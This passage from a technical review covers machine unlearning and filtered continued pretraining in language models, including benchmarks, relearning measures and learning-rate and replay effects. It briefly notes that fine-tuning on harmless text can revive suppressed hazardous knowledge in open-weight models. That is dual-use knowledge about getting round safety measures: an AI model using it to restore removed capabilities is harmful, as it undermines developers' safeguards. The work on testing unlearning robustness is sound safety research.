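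The slow decline comes from the small fact-specific changes described in the previous section, which reversing the common shift does not repair.

The balance between hiding and erosion therefore depends on the new training data and the network:

| Condition | Effect on old facts |
|---|---|
| Keys share structure, new answers come from one region, and the network has normalization | Collapse, partial recovery, then slow erosion |
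| New answers come from all regions | Slow erosion without a collapse |
| Keys share little structure | Slow erosion without a collapse |
| No normalization | Collapse without recovery |
| New subjects continue to give shared clues to their answers | Collapse that training may never reverse |

Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by subtracting the average change in the old facts' output scores from the transformer's predictions. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow erosion. They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters, on facts it already knew. Recall of these facts fell, recovered and then eroded when they taught the model random details about invented people, but it never recovered when they taught the model the makers of real products. Their explanation is that the kind of product gives a clue to its maker, so the common shift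 stays useful.

Most of the knowledge was still there in both cases. In each weight matrix, Palit and colleagues removed the single direction that accounted for the largest part of the change since training began. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The result comes from one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways, so the explanation for the missing recovery is less certain than the finding that the old facts could be restored.

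Ordinary filtered text should produce only a weak common shift, because it covers nearly every kind of answer and the base model already predicts it well, so the errors are less likely to push in one direction. Slow erosion should then dominate, as in the gradient account of forgetting. A narrow mixture of code or mathematics could cause a larger shift and hide the topic for a while, or for as long as the shift remained useful. A developer who tested only when performance on the topic was lowest might report that the knowledge was gone, when more of the same training would bring it back. Testing at several checkpoints would help expose this, as would Palit and colleagues' weight edit, which needs only the weights from before and after the run.

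### Starting loss and curvature

The speed of relearning depends on how far the loss has to fall and on how easily training can reduce it. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, combine the two in one measure. If $\theta_t$ are the weights after relearning for time $t$, and $L_F^*$ is the lowest loss that the model can reach on the forget set, the relearning convergence delay is

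$$\text{RCD}=\int_0^\infty\left[L_F(\theta_t)-L_F^*\right]dt$$

This measure is the area between the relearning curve and its final level. It is small if the curve starts low or falls quickly. Counting the steps to a target score would not distinguish a model that improves at once from one that stays poor until just before it reaches the target.

For gradient descent on a convex loss, which has the shape of a bowl, Tran and Woo derive an upper limit:

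$$\text{RCD}\leq\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}\left[L_F(\theta_0)-L_F^*\right]$$

The term in brackets is the excess loss at the start. The values $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the curvatures in the steepest and flattest directions, and their ratio is the condition number. A step must be short enough not to overshoot in the steepest direction, so progress in a much flatter direction is slow.

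Suppose two models both start with an excess loss of 0.30, so that a test before relearning could not distinguish them. In the first, all of the excess loss lies in the steepest direction, and one well-chosen step removes it. In the second, it lies in a direction 100 times flatter, where each step covers only 1% of the remaining distance. After 100 steps, the second model still has an excess loss of 0.04. Summed over all steps, its excess loss is about 15, compared with 0.30 for the first model.

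The same distinction helps explain why hidden knowledge returns quickly. In Palit and colleagues' simple model, errors shared by all $n$ training facts affect each hidden state with weight $\alpha$, while one fact's own error affects its state with weight $1/n$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and there are 1,000 facts, the shared error has 500 times the weight. Training can therefore undo a shift that hides every fact much sooner than it can teach each fact separately. A suppressed model may mostly need to reverse such a shift, while a model that was never trained on the facts has to learn each one. After a short run on filtered text, a base model would also start with very little excess loss, so its relearning delay should be short for both reasons.

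The limit is only a rough guide for language models because their loss is not convex. The loss is also usually almost flat in some directions, which makes the condition number enormous and the limit almost uninformative. Since the limit is an upper bound, a large value does not prove that relearning will be slow.

Tran and Woo's experiments with image models only partly support the idea. When classifiers had to forget randomly chosen images, further training on retained images alone left the forgotten ones easy to relearn. Adding random noise to the weights during unlearning delayed relearning for longer. But with Stable Diffusion, an image generator they retrained with Adam, combining noise with gradient ascent shortened the delay, from 538 to 517 with one unlearning method and from 530 to 507 with another. Adam rescales the step for each weight, so a theory based on plain gradient descent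 may rank methods incorrectly, which is a serious limitation for language models.

### When harmless text revives knowledge

After active unlearning, a model may recover knowledge of a topic without seeing any text on it, which researchers call benign relearning. In the TOFU experiment from *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, the model had unlearned the answers to questions such as "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City?" Training it on questions about the names of different authors restored the missing names. Sentence structure mattered more than topic in this experiment.

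This probably happened because unlearning had mainly suppressed the wording of the answers. It lowered the probability of stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" more than that of the names that followed. When new examples made the phrase likely again, the names returned with it. The two kinds of name question also produced similar gradients, so training on one changed the weights in much the same direction as training on the other would have.

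*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that related text loses most of its advantage in restoring unlearned knowledge when all models receive the same number of updates. In an earlier benchmark, text closer in subject to the unlearned material had restored more knowledge, but each model was trained for one pass through datasets of different sizes, so some received more updates. In a test with Harry Potter trivia, even meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as a description of the character.

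Rewriting the questions in many forms before unlearning made the suppression much more durable. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on these varied questions, none of the missing names returned during the relearning test. The varied wording made the model suppress the names rather than one common sentence pattern. Real documents on a topic vary much more than the original questions did, so the large recovery seen with those questions may exaggerate the effect of sentence structure on real knowledge.

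Filtered continued pretraining carries this risk when a developer has applied unlearning first, as with the circuit-broken models that recovered after training on Wikipedia text. A filter that removes documents by subject keeps documents on other subjects that are written in a similar style. For example, papers on plant diseases use much the same sentence patterns as papers on dangerous viruses, and exam questions in every science look alike. Training on such text could restore a model's knowledge of a topic even if the filter had removed every document about it.

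Reversing the order would avoid this problem during the developer's own training, but users of an open-weight model could still fine-tune it on harmless text. A developer who combines the two methods should therefore test the model again after the filtered run and after some ordinary fine-tuning.

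## What have unlearning benchmarks found when models train only on retained data?

Image classifiers forget almost nothing when researchers train them further on the retained images alone. Unlearning researchers have run this experiment since at least 2019. Many of them wanted to honour deletion requests under privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR, and retraining a model for every request would cost too much. The simplest alternative is fine-tuning the existing model on the retained data, which is a small version of filtered continued pretraining. There is much less evidence for language models, partly because some benchmarks leave this method out.

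### A baseline and a target with similar names

Let $\theta_0$ be a model's weights before any training on the benchmark's data, $F$ the forget set and $R$ the retained data. A benchmark can then compare three models:

$$\theta_{\text{full}}=\text{Train}(\theta_0,\,F\cup R)$$

$$\theta_{\text{retrained}}=\text{Train}(\theta_0,\,R)$$

$$\theta_{\text{baseline}}=\text{Train}(\theta_{\text{full}},\,R)$$

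The retrained model, which some papers call the retain model, is the benchmark's never-exposed model and the target for every unlearning method. The retained-only baseline is one such method. Descriptions of the two can sound identical because both end with training on $R$ alone. For example, *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes its retain model by fine-tuning a separate copy of a language model on only the retained data. That copy is a retrained model because it starts from $\theta_0$.

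Confusing the two can reverse a conclusion. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, trained a small network to recognise ten celebrities and then tried to make it forget one of them. On that person's pictures, the full model had an error rate of 0%, the retained-only baseline 0% and the retrained model 100%. The baseline therefore covered none of the distance to the target:

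$$\frac{E_{\text{baseline}}-E_{\text{full}}}{E_{\text{retrained}}-E_{\text{full}}}=\frac{0-0}{100-0}=0$$

Someone who mistook the retrained model for the baseline would replace the first zero with 100 and conclude that training on the other nine celebrities had completely erased the model's knowledge of the tenth.

### Results in image classification

Golatkar and colleagues trained the full model for 50 passes through the pictures of the ten celebrities, then trained the baseline for ten more passes through the retained pictures at the same learning rate. That extra fifth of the original training would be 110 billion tokens for the models in *Deep Ignorance*, far more than a short run of one billion.

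*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) used the same baseline with the same settings. The table gives error rates on the forget set, with the first five rows from Golatkar and colleagues and the last two from Kurmanji and colleagues. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and All-CNN and ResNet are two image network designs. The full model's error was 0% in every row.

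| What the network had to forget | Network | Retained-only baseline | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One celebrity | All-CNN | 0.0% | 100% |
| 100 pictures of one celebrity | All-CNN | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| One CIFAR-10 class | All-CNN | 10.0% | 100% |
| One CIFAR-10 class | ResNet | 0.7% | 100% |
| 100 pictures from one CIFAR-10 class | All-CNN | 0.0% | 19.3% |
| One CIFAR-10 class | ResNet | 0.0% | 100% |
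| 25 pictures from one of five CIFAR classes | ResNet | 0.0% | 28.8% |

The retrained model recognised most of the forgotten pictures when other pictures from the same class remained in the data. The baseline still fell short of the target in this case because it recognised every forgotten picture.

Kurmanji and colleagues report one apparent exception. When an All-CNN had to forget 25 pictures of one of five celebrities, the baseline's average error on those pictures rose to 19%. But the standard deviation was 40 points, and the error on retained pictures also rose, so some runs had probably failed.

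The baseline also showed no benefit in a privacy test. Kurmanji and colleagues trained an attacker to distinguish pictures the network was supposed to forget from pictures it had never seen, using only the network's loss on each one. Random guessing would be right half the time. For a ResNet that had to forget a CIFAR-10 class, the attacker was right 71% of the time against the full model, 76% against the baseline and 49% against the retrained model. The baseline made the attack slightly more accurate in three of the four CIFAR-10 set-ups.

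### Why the classifiers kept what they had learned

These networks already classified every retained picture correctly, so further training had very little to change. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) analyses an extreme version of this situation, linear regression with more weights than examples. Such a model can fit all of its training data exactly. If $X_R$ holds the retained inputs and $y_R$ their correct outputs, the gradient of the squared error on the retained data is

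$$X_R^\top(X_R\,w-y_R)=0$$

The term in brackets is zero because the fit is exact, so the weights don't change and the loss on the forget set stays at zero. This is the special case of the converged model discussed earlier in which $g_F$ is zero, so even the slow forgetting predicted there does not occur.

Golatkar and colleagues found something similar in a real network. They moved the weights in a straight line from the full model to one retrained without the forgotten data, and the loss on the retained data stayed almost flat. The weights could therefore reach the retrained model without the loss rising much, but training on the retained data would do little to push them towards it.

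Kurmanji and colleagues note that their image classifiers overfitted more than usual because they trained them without data augmentation (random changes to the pictures). A base model trains on most of its text only once or a few times, and its loss on retained text stays well above zero. Its weights will therefore keep changing during further training, so the image results may underestimate how much it would forget. But as the gradient measurements showed, some of those changes could also improve its performance on the removed topic.

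### When the retained data contradict the forget set

In another experiment, the retained data contradicted what the network had to forget. Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the labels on 50 training pictures from each of two CIFAR classes, half of each class. They trained a ResNet on the full dataset and treated the 100 mislabelled pictures as the forget set. The network mistook one class for the other on an average of 92 out of 200 test pictures. After fine-tuning on only the correctly labelled data, it still did so on 79, while a model trained from scratch on the same data did so on 18. Fine-tuning closed about 17% of the gap between the two models, an improvement not much larger than the variation between runs.

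Retained-only training sometimes worked much better after part of the network was reset. A method called EU-k returns the last block of layers to its weights from before it saw the forget set, then trains that block on retained data with the earlier layers frozen. EU-k raised a ResNet's error on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 98.8%, while the same procedure without the reset, called CF-k, raised it to only 0.03%. But in the same kind of network, EU-k raised the error on a forgotten celebrity to only 4%. It also saved little time, running 1.4 times as fast as full retraining on the CIFAR-10 task, compared with 3.8 times for ordinary fine-tuning.

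*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) reports that many of the top entries in a 2023 unlearning competition used variations of CF-k and EU-k. Resetting layers would be harder with a base model. If the topic appeared throughout pretraining, the developer has no recent checkpoint that wasn't trained on it, and restoring layers from a very early checkpoint would also undo much of their general training.

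Kurmanji and colleagues' own method, SCRUB, uses the forget set directly. It begins with two copies of the full model, a frozen teacher and a student. Let $d(x)$ measure how far the student's predictions on picture $x$ are from the teacher's, and $\ell(x)$ the student's ordinary classification loss. The student learns to minimize

$$\alpha\,\overline{d}_R+\gamma\,\overline{\ell}_R-\overline{d}_F$$

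where the bars are averages over the retained or forget set, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are adjustable constants. The student therefore copies the teacher on retained pictures and moves away from it on forgotten ones. In practice, SCRUB alternates between passes over the two sets and finishes with several passes over the retained one.

SCRUB raised the error on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 100% and reduced mix-ups in the mislabelling test to about 20. Since the baseline used much the same retained data and barely changed anything, most of the forgetting must have come from the passes over the forget set. With too few of those passes, the error on forgotten pictures fell again as training on retained ones continued, much like benign relearning in language models.

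### Benchmarks for language models

For language models, producing the retrained model usually takes most of the compute in such a comparison. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reduces this compute by using invented facts. Each of the 200 authors described earlier has 20 questions and answers, and the task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. A researcher can fine-tune one copy of a model on all the authors and another on only the retained ones. The second copy serves as the retrained model, and making it takes a short fine-tuning run instead of a new pretraining run.

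Maini and colleagues compare models with a measure called the truth ratio. They take a reworded version of the correct answer, $\tilde a$, and five wrong answers in the same form:

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\text{average of } P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}\text{ over wrong answers }\hat a}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents adjust for the length of each answer. If a model gives the correct answer an adjusted probability of 0.4 and the wrong ones an average of 0.1, the ratio is 0.25. A model that hadn't learned the correct answer would have a ratio closer to 1. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. Maini and colleagues tested four unlearning methods and found none of them effective.

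TOFU's rules mostly exclude the retained-only baseline, because they require the compute used for unlearning to grow in proportion to the size of the forget set. In the smallest task, the forget set has 40 questions and the retained set has 3,960, so one pass over the retained data is 99 times as long as one over the forget set. Anyone who did run the baseline would need to interpret the scores carefully, because training on questions about some invented authors can teach a model to guess answers about others.

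MUSE, another 2024 benchmark, deals with copyrighted text and also inserts its material by fine-tuning, using news articles and Harry Potter texts (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*). A model has to lose both the exact wording and the knowledge in the deleted documents. MUSE also tests for privacy leaks, and whether a method still works on larger forget sets and after repeated deletion requests.

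Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built on both benchmarks in DUSK, which tests what happens when retained and deleted documents overlap. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, while each document also has 12 professors of its own. One document is the forget set. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B on all five documents to make the full model, and on the other four to make the retrained one. The scores measure how closely the models' answers match the correct ones, from 0 to 100:

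| Facts | Full model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the deleted document | 83.8 | 5.2 |
| In all five documents | 98.6 | 98.3 |
| Only in retained documents | 88.7 | 84.8 |

The first row can be misread in the same way as the celebrity example. The score of 5.2 after training "only on retained documents" belongs to a model that never read the deleted document, so it doesn't show that the baseline succeeded. The second row shows a limit on what any form of filtering can achieve, since deleting a document made almost no difference to facts that other documents repeated.

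DUSK does not include the retained-only baseline. Jeung and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods, all of which use the deleted document. Some add ordinary training on retained documents, but the results reveal little about what that training does by itself. With the added training, the score on deleted facts was higher for gradient ascent (38.2 instead of 24.3) but lower for negative preference optimisation (27.1 instead of 43.0). In each pair, the version that forgot more had also lost more of the retained facts, so the differences may reflect how far each run had gone when it stopped.

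Bordt and colleagues' experiment comes closer to the missing baseline. In it, a model lost most of its gain on inserted test questions during ordinary pretraining. But the run lasted 25,000 steps, much longer than unlearning researchers normally consider.

### Inserted facts and pretrained facts

TOFU, MUSE and DUSK insert their material by brief fine-tuning. Peleg and colleagues, like others, object that real unwanted knowledge is more entangled with the rest of what a model has learned. Other benchmarks, such as WMDP, test knowledge from pretraining instead. This is more realistic, but researchers can rarely afford the retrained model that would serve as the standard for successful unlearning.

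Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared the two kinds of knowledge directly. Their benchmark, GEMMU, is for models that accept both pictures and text, and covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, along with 40 invented people and 40 invented landmarks. They fine-tuned two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on the invented ones. Then they used negative preference optimisation to make the models forget either real or invented faces, and either real or invented landmarks, with the same settings each time.

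In both models, performance on the invented subjects collapsed within the first pass through the forget set, while performance on the real subjects fell much more slowly. Averaged over eight unlearning methods, the difference was smaller but in the same direction. Chew and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to methods that barely worked or that wrecked the model.

GEMMU also omits the retained-only baseline, so the comparison doesn't measure how quickly a model forgets pretrained facts when further training leaves them out. But these facts were slow to disappear even when training targeted them directly, so training on retained text alone, which doesn't target them, will probably take longer. Good results for the baseline on TOFU would therefore be weak evidence that it could remove a topic from a base model.

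The way Chew and colleagues inserted the facts may have widened the gap. They both taught and unlearned the facts with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. They acknowledge that training all the weights might give different results. The models had also probably seen the real subjects far more often than the invented ones, and in more varied contexts.

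### Must forgetting pretrained knowledge cost something?

Chew and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the difference. When fine-tuning inserted the facts, a developer can remove them by subtracting the fine-tuning update, which returns the model to $\theta_0$ with its earlier knowledge intact. That doesn't work for facts learned in pretraining, because $\theta_0$ already contains them, so the developer has to find new weights.

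Let $s_T$ be the model's score on the target knowledge and $s_H$ its score on other knowledge. Forgetting succeeds when $s_T$ has fallen by at least $\gamma$. The proof makes three assumptions about the region around $\theta_0$:

1. Moving the weights a distance $D$ changes $s_T$ by at most $KD$.
2. The slope of $s_H$ at $\theta_0$ is at most $\varepsilon_0$, so the model is already close to its best on other knowledge.
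3. Moving a distance $D$ in any direction leaves $s_H$ at least $\tfrac{\mu}{2}D^2$ below what its slope at $\theta_0$ would predict.

By the first assumption, the weights must move at least $\gamma/K$. By the other two, a move of length $D$ lowers $s_H$ by at least $\tfrac{\mu}{2}D^2-\varepsilon_0 D$. Provided that $\varepsilon_0<\mu\gamma/2K$, putting the two together gives

$$s_H(\theta_0)-s_H(\theta_u)\;\geq\;\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}\;>\;0$$

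where $\theta_u$ are the weights after unlearning. With the invented values $\gamma=1$, $K=2$, $\mu=0.8$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.05$, the weights must move at least 0.5, and the score on other knowledge falls by at least 0.075. Doubling the required forgetting raises the minimum cost to 0.35.

Filtered continued pretraining normally maintains or improves a model's performance on retained text. Under the assumptions, if $s_H$ does not fall, the weights can have moved at most $2\varepsilon_0/\mu$, or 0.125 in the example, but forgetting requires them to move 0.5. So if the assumptions held for retained text, training could not make the model forget the topic without harming retained knowledge or leaving the region.

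Chew and colleagues describe the third assumption as strong, and the proof depends mostly on it. It requires a penalty for moving in every direction, whereas Golatkar and colleagues found an almost flat path from the full classifier to the retrained one. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models also performed nearly as well on general tests as the unfiltered model, so a model can lack knowledge of a topic with little loss of other abilities. However, those models were trained separately, starting from random weights, and may lie far outside the region that the proof covers.

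GEMMU's own results cast doubt on the second assumption. SCRUB reduced Qwen3-VL's accuracy on text-only multiple-choice questions about the forgotten subjects from 86% to 41%, while accuracy on unseen questions about the retained subjects rose from 85% to 87%. The original model could therefore still improve on the retained subjects, and training could achieve this while weakening its knowledge of the forgotten ones. But SCRUB also trains on the forget set, so this result does not show that training on retained text alone would have the same effect.

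## Can training settings be chosen so that the topic is forgotten?

Developers choose settings for continued pretraining that preserve what the model already knows. A higher learning rate and a longer run would make the model forget more, but it would probably also lose knowledge it was meant to keep. One method has removed capabilities about as thoroughly as training from scratch on filtered data, but it deliberately damages the whole network and then rebuilds it, which requires most of the training that a new run would.

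### How far to raise the learning rate

Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, took a 410-million-parameter model trained on the Pile, a mixed English corpus, and continued its training on SlimPajama, a newer corpus from similar sources. They tried rewarming the learning rate to half its original peak, the full peak and twice the peak. The higher the new peak, the better the model learned SlimPajama and the worse it predicted the Pile.

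They then rewarmed the model while training it on the Pile again. Its loss on the Pile rose in much the same way and had not recovered after 50 billion tokens. Rewarming can therefore make a model worse at a subject even when the data still includes that subject. If a model gets worse at virology during a rewarmed run on filtered text, the filter may not be the cause.

Parmar and colleagues' recipe avoids this damage. In their tests, resuming at the original run's minimum learning rate gave higher accuracy than resuming with a higher peak rate. With a low-rate schedule, 300 billion more tokens of the original data mix raised their model's average score on four benchmarks from 48.9% to 51.5%. A developer who follows the standard advice should expect the model to improve slightly and probably to retain its knowledge of the topic.

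Continued training on ordinary web text can even improve a model's memory of old facts. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models further on educational web pages collected after the models' knowledge cutoffs. At the best learning rate for each model, five of the six got better at answering questions about news from before the cutoff. About 60–70% of the web addresses had appeared in earlier crawls, so much of the text probably repeated what the models had already been trained on. Filtered text would likewise reinforce what a model had learned about everything except the removed topic.

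Individual answers changed a lot more than these averages show. On true-or-false questions about the older news, between 8.5% and 13.1% of answers went from right to wrong, depending on the model. Across all their runs, Öncel and colleagues found that a model lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one it gained. Some of these changes must come from lucky guesses that came out differently the second time.

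Their most encouraging result for a developer who wants forgetting comes from a test of nine learning rates on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. Its recall of news peaked at a rate of 0.00003 and had dropped sharply by 0.0003, while its average score on thirteen general benchmarks was still rising. There may be a range of rates at which a model loses specific facts but keeps its general skills. However, the test covered only one model, and recall fell for news from both before and after the cutoff, so a high rate gives the developer no way to choose which facts the model loses.

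### Why a high rate damages everything

A simple approximation explains why the learning rate is such a blunt control. Suppose that the model's weights are close to a minimum of its loss on some body of text, and that training moves them by $\Delta$. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, estimate the rise in loss as

$$\Delta L\approx\tfrac12\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\kappa$$

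where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of movement. Applying this to the topic and the retained text separately, and dividing one by the other, gives

$$\frac{\Delta L_F}{\Delta L_R}\approx\frac{\kappa_F}{\kappa_R}$$

A higher learning rate moves the weights further and so raises the loss on both the topic and the retained text, but it changes the ratio of the two losses only if it also changes the direction of movement. Any selective forgetting has to come from the subsequent training on retained text, which repairs the damage to retained knowledge but also repairs whatever the topic shares with that text.

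A high learning rate also causes more forgetting for the same amount of learning. *PaLoRA* (2026) derives that halving the step size halves what the model learns from that step but cuts the expected forgetting to a quarter. By that rule, a model trained at ten times the learning rate for a tenth as many steps would learn about as much and forget ten times as much.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found the same pattern when they fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on conversations. Among runs that had reached the same training loss, the models trained at higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general abilities, which a developer would want to keep. Their internal features had also rotated further from those of the base model.

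Forgetting also depends on the starting checkpoint. Watts and colleagues found that small models forgot less in later training if their pretraining had used a higher peak learning rate or a shorter final decay. Rofin and colleagues similarly concluded that decaying the learning rate makes a model forget more, because it makes the loss more sharply curved. Sharpness-aware minimization, which favors weights where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, can also reduce forgetting. It cut forgetting by 80% in a 60-million-parameter model later trained on code.

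Two released models could therefore forget very different amounts during the same filtered run, and a checkpoint whose learning rate has fully decayed should forget the most. But these experiments measured curvature and forgetting on general text. A fragile base model would be more likely to lose its other knowledge as well as the topic.

### Longer runs, smaller batches and the final decay

A developer can also move the weights further by training for longer. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the losses of models with up to 1.7 billion parameters as they switched from one corpus to another. It has one part for ordinary training progress, including the effect of the final decay, and another for the change of data:

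$$\Delta L_{\text{shift}}=B\left(1-(1+E\,S)^{-\beta}\right)$$

$S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps of the continued run, and $B$, $E$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The shift grows quickly at first, then more slowly. As $S$ grows without bound, Wang and colleagues expect the loss to reach that of a model trained from scratch on the new corpus alone, which for filtered text would be the never-exposed model.

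A short run moves very little along this curve. In the main pretraining run of *Deep Ignorance*, the learning rates at each step add up to about 18.6. A run of 240 steps that starts at three quarters of the peak rate and decays steadily to zero adds about 0.027, or 0.15% of that total. Reaching a tenth of the total at the full peak rate would take about 6,200 steps, or 26 billion tokens.

The formula would also be hard to use for a narrow topic. Rearranging the weighted average from the first section gives the topic's loss as

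$$L_F=\frac{L_D-(1-f)L_R}{f}$$

If the topic makes up 1% of the corpus, an error of 0.01 in the forecast for the full corpus becomes an error of 1.0 in the forecast for the topic. That error is larger than the effect of filtering in most of the experiments described earlier.

Smaller batches mean more updates for the same amount of text, so at an unchanged learning rate they should weaken both the model's knowledge of the topic and the skills it is meant to keep. Training on the retained text can then repair some of the damage to those skills.

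Stronger weight decay should be somewhat more selective, since it mainly erases weights that the model doesn't need to predict the retained text. At ten times the usual strength, this would take about 3,300 steps instead of 33,000. But along with the virology, the model could lose other knowledge that it rarely needs for that text, such as an obscure language.

The shape of the learning-rate decay affects both how much a model forgets and when to test it. Holding the rate high for most of the run moves the weights further, and a final decay then improves the model's general performance. Its performance on the topic may improve during that decay too. When Gupta and colleagues continued training on the Pile, the model's losses on the Pile and SlimPajama rose and fell together. They suggest that the model climbs out of a minimum as the rate rises and slides back towards it as the rate falls.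 Temporary damage could therefore look like forgetting in a test midway through the run, so the comparison should wait until the decay has finished.

### Replay protects the topic's neighbours

Replay is the most effective of the usual protections against forgetting. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, measured its effect on a 405-million-parameter model that had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They continued with either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama or 200 billion tokens of German web text, and replaced part of the new text with text from the Pile. The loss on the Pile started at 2.17 and ended as follows:

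| Share of Pile text in the continued run | After SlimPajama | After German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 3.56 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.83 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.57 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.46 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.24 |
| Model trained from scratch on the new text alone | 2.51 | 3.97 |

In both cases, without replay, the model's loss on the Pile rose more than three quarters of the way to that of a model that had never trained on it. A very long run with a fully rewarmed learning rate can evidently cause a lot of forgetting, at least as measured by the loss. But these runs were as long as the original training or two thirds as long, so they would save little or no compute compared with filtering the data and training from scratch. Ibrahim and colleagues also did not test how quickly the models could relearn the Pile.

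Just 1% replay prevented more than half of the forgetting. The documents that an imperfect filter misses could have a similar effect. If the filter catches 98% of the documents on a topic, the model still trains on that topic at 2% of the old rate. The comparison is rough, because 1% of these runs was two or three billion tokens, far more than a filter for a narrow subject would miss. Still, a filter that is good enough for training from scratch may miss too much for an existing model to forget the topic.

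Continued pretraining on filtered text is mostly replay, since nearly all of the text resembles the base model's original training data. Replay is the best-known protection against forgetting, and here it covers every topic that wasn't removed, including the general biology that virology depends on.

Replay can also offset the forgetting caused by a high learning rate. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small English models on Spanish and found that, with replay, the models could learn quickly at a high rate with little forgetting. *GeRe* (2025) reports that replaying general text kept scores on academic questions fairly high even after large increases in the learning rate. If a developer raises the rate to erase virology and adds replay to protect other skills, the two changes work against each other. The model will forget selectively only if the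 replay restores the other skills without also restoring virology.

The repair will probably be uneven. *When to Review* (2026) points out that a model remembers some examples after one review but quickly forgets others, so replaying text uniformly wastes training on examples it would have remembered anyway and misses the ones it forgets quickly. After a harsh run, the permanent losses would probably include rare facts that the developer wanted to keep.

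If the original training data are private, a developer can generate replay text from the model itself. Marek and colleagues found that generated text worked about as well as real pretraining text when they trained the model to keep its old predictions on the replay text. But a base model also generates text about the topic being removed. When Marek and colleagues sampled from a small Llama model with no prompt, one of the first three documents was a report of a clinical trial. A developer trying to remove medical knowledge would have to filter the generated text as well.

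O'Brien has been surprised by how often safety researchers leave replay out of continued pretraining and then struggle with the incoherent models and catastrophic forgetting that result. If such a model can no longer answer questions about viruses, the cause may be general damage rather than targeted forgetting of that topic.

### How to measure selectivity

An experiment could separate the effect of the filter from the effect of the training settings. It needs a base model, a matching never-exposed model such as the ones O'Brien and colleagues released, and several peak learning rates. At each rate, the experimenter runs three continuations with the same number of tokens, batch size and schedule:

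1. The base model trains on filtered text.
2. The base model trains on unfiltered text from the same source.
3. The never-exposed model trains on the filtered text.

After the decay, the experimenter measures each model's loss on the topic, on neighbouring subjects such as general biology, and on unrelated text. With $\eta$ for the peak learning rate, the share of the distance to ignorance that the filter accounts for is

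$$\phi(\eta)=\frac{L_F^{\text{filtered}}-L_F^{\text{unfiltered}}}{L_F^{\text{never-exposed}}-L_F^{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Peak learning rate | Model | Loss on the topic | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base model, no further training | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| 0.00003 | Base model, unfiltered text | 2.48 | 2.38 |
| 0.00003 | Base model, filtered text | 2.49 | 2.38 |
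| 0.0003 | Base model, unfiltered text | 2.56 | 2.46 |
| 0.0003 | Base model, filtered text | 2.60 | 2.46 |
| 0.0003 | Never-exposed model, filtered text | 2.86 | 2.46 |

At the higher rate, the topic's loss rose by 0.10 in the filtered run and by 0.06 in the unfiltered run. The filter therefore accounts for 0.04 of the 0.30 difference in loss between the unfiltered and never-exposed models, or 13%. Without the unfiltered run as a control, the filter would have appeared to achieve a third of the effect of filtering from scratch. Even 13% may be too high, because the unfiltered run also trained its model further on the topic.

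Plotting the topic's loss against the general loss across learning rates would help distinguish selective forgetting from general damage. The unfiltered runs show how much the topic's loss rises from general damage alone. If the filtered runs fall on the same curve, the settings have only made the model worse overall. If they lie above it, the forgetting is somewhat selective, and the best learning rate is the one with the largest gap at an acceptable general loss. A similar plot for neighbouring subjects would show how much harmless biology the model lost along with the virology.

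The relearning test comes last. It is needed because a high loss on the topic could mean that the knowledge is suppressed rather than forgotten. The test should include both LoRA and training the whole model. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, LoRA brought back unlearned answers faster than full training did, although it changes far fewer parameters.

### Copying a model that never learned the topic

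Suppose the best settings worked perfectly by every test of the model's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) created that situation directly in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, which was the topic to be removed. They trained a second model, called the oracle, on the English alone to serve as the never-exposed model.

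They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on both English and Korean text, a technique called distillation. For each position in the text, the training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions,

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_x p_{\text{oracle}}(x)\log\frac{p_{\text{oracle}}(x)}{p_{\text{student}}(x)}$$

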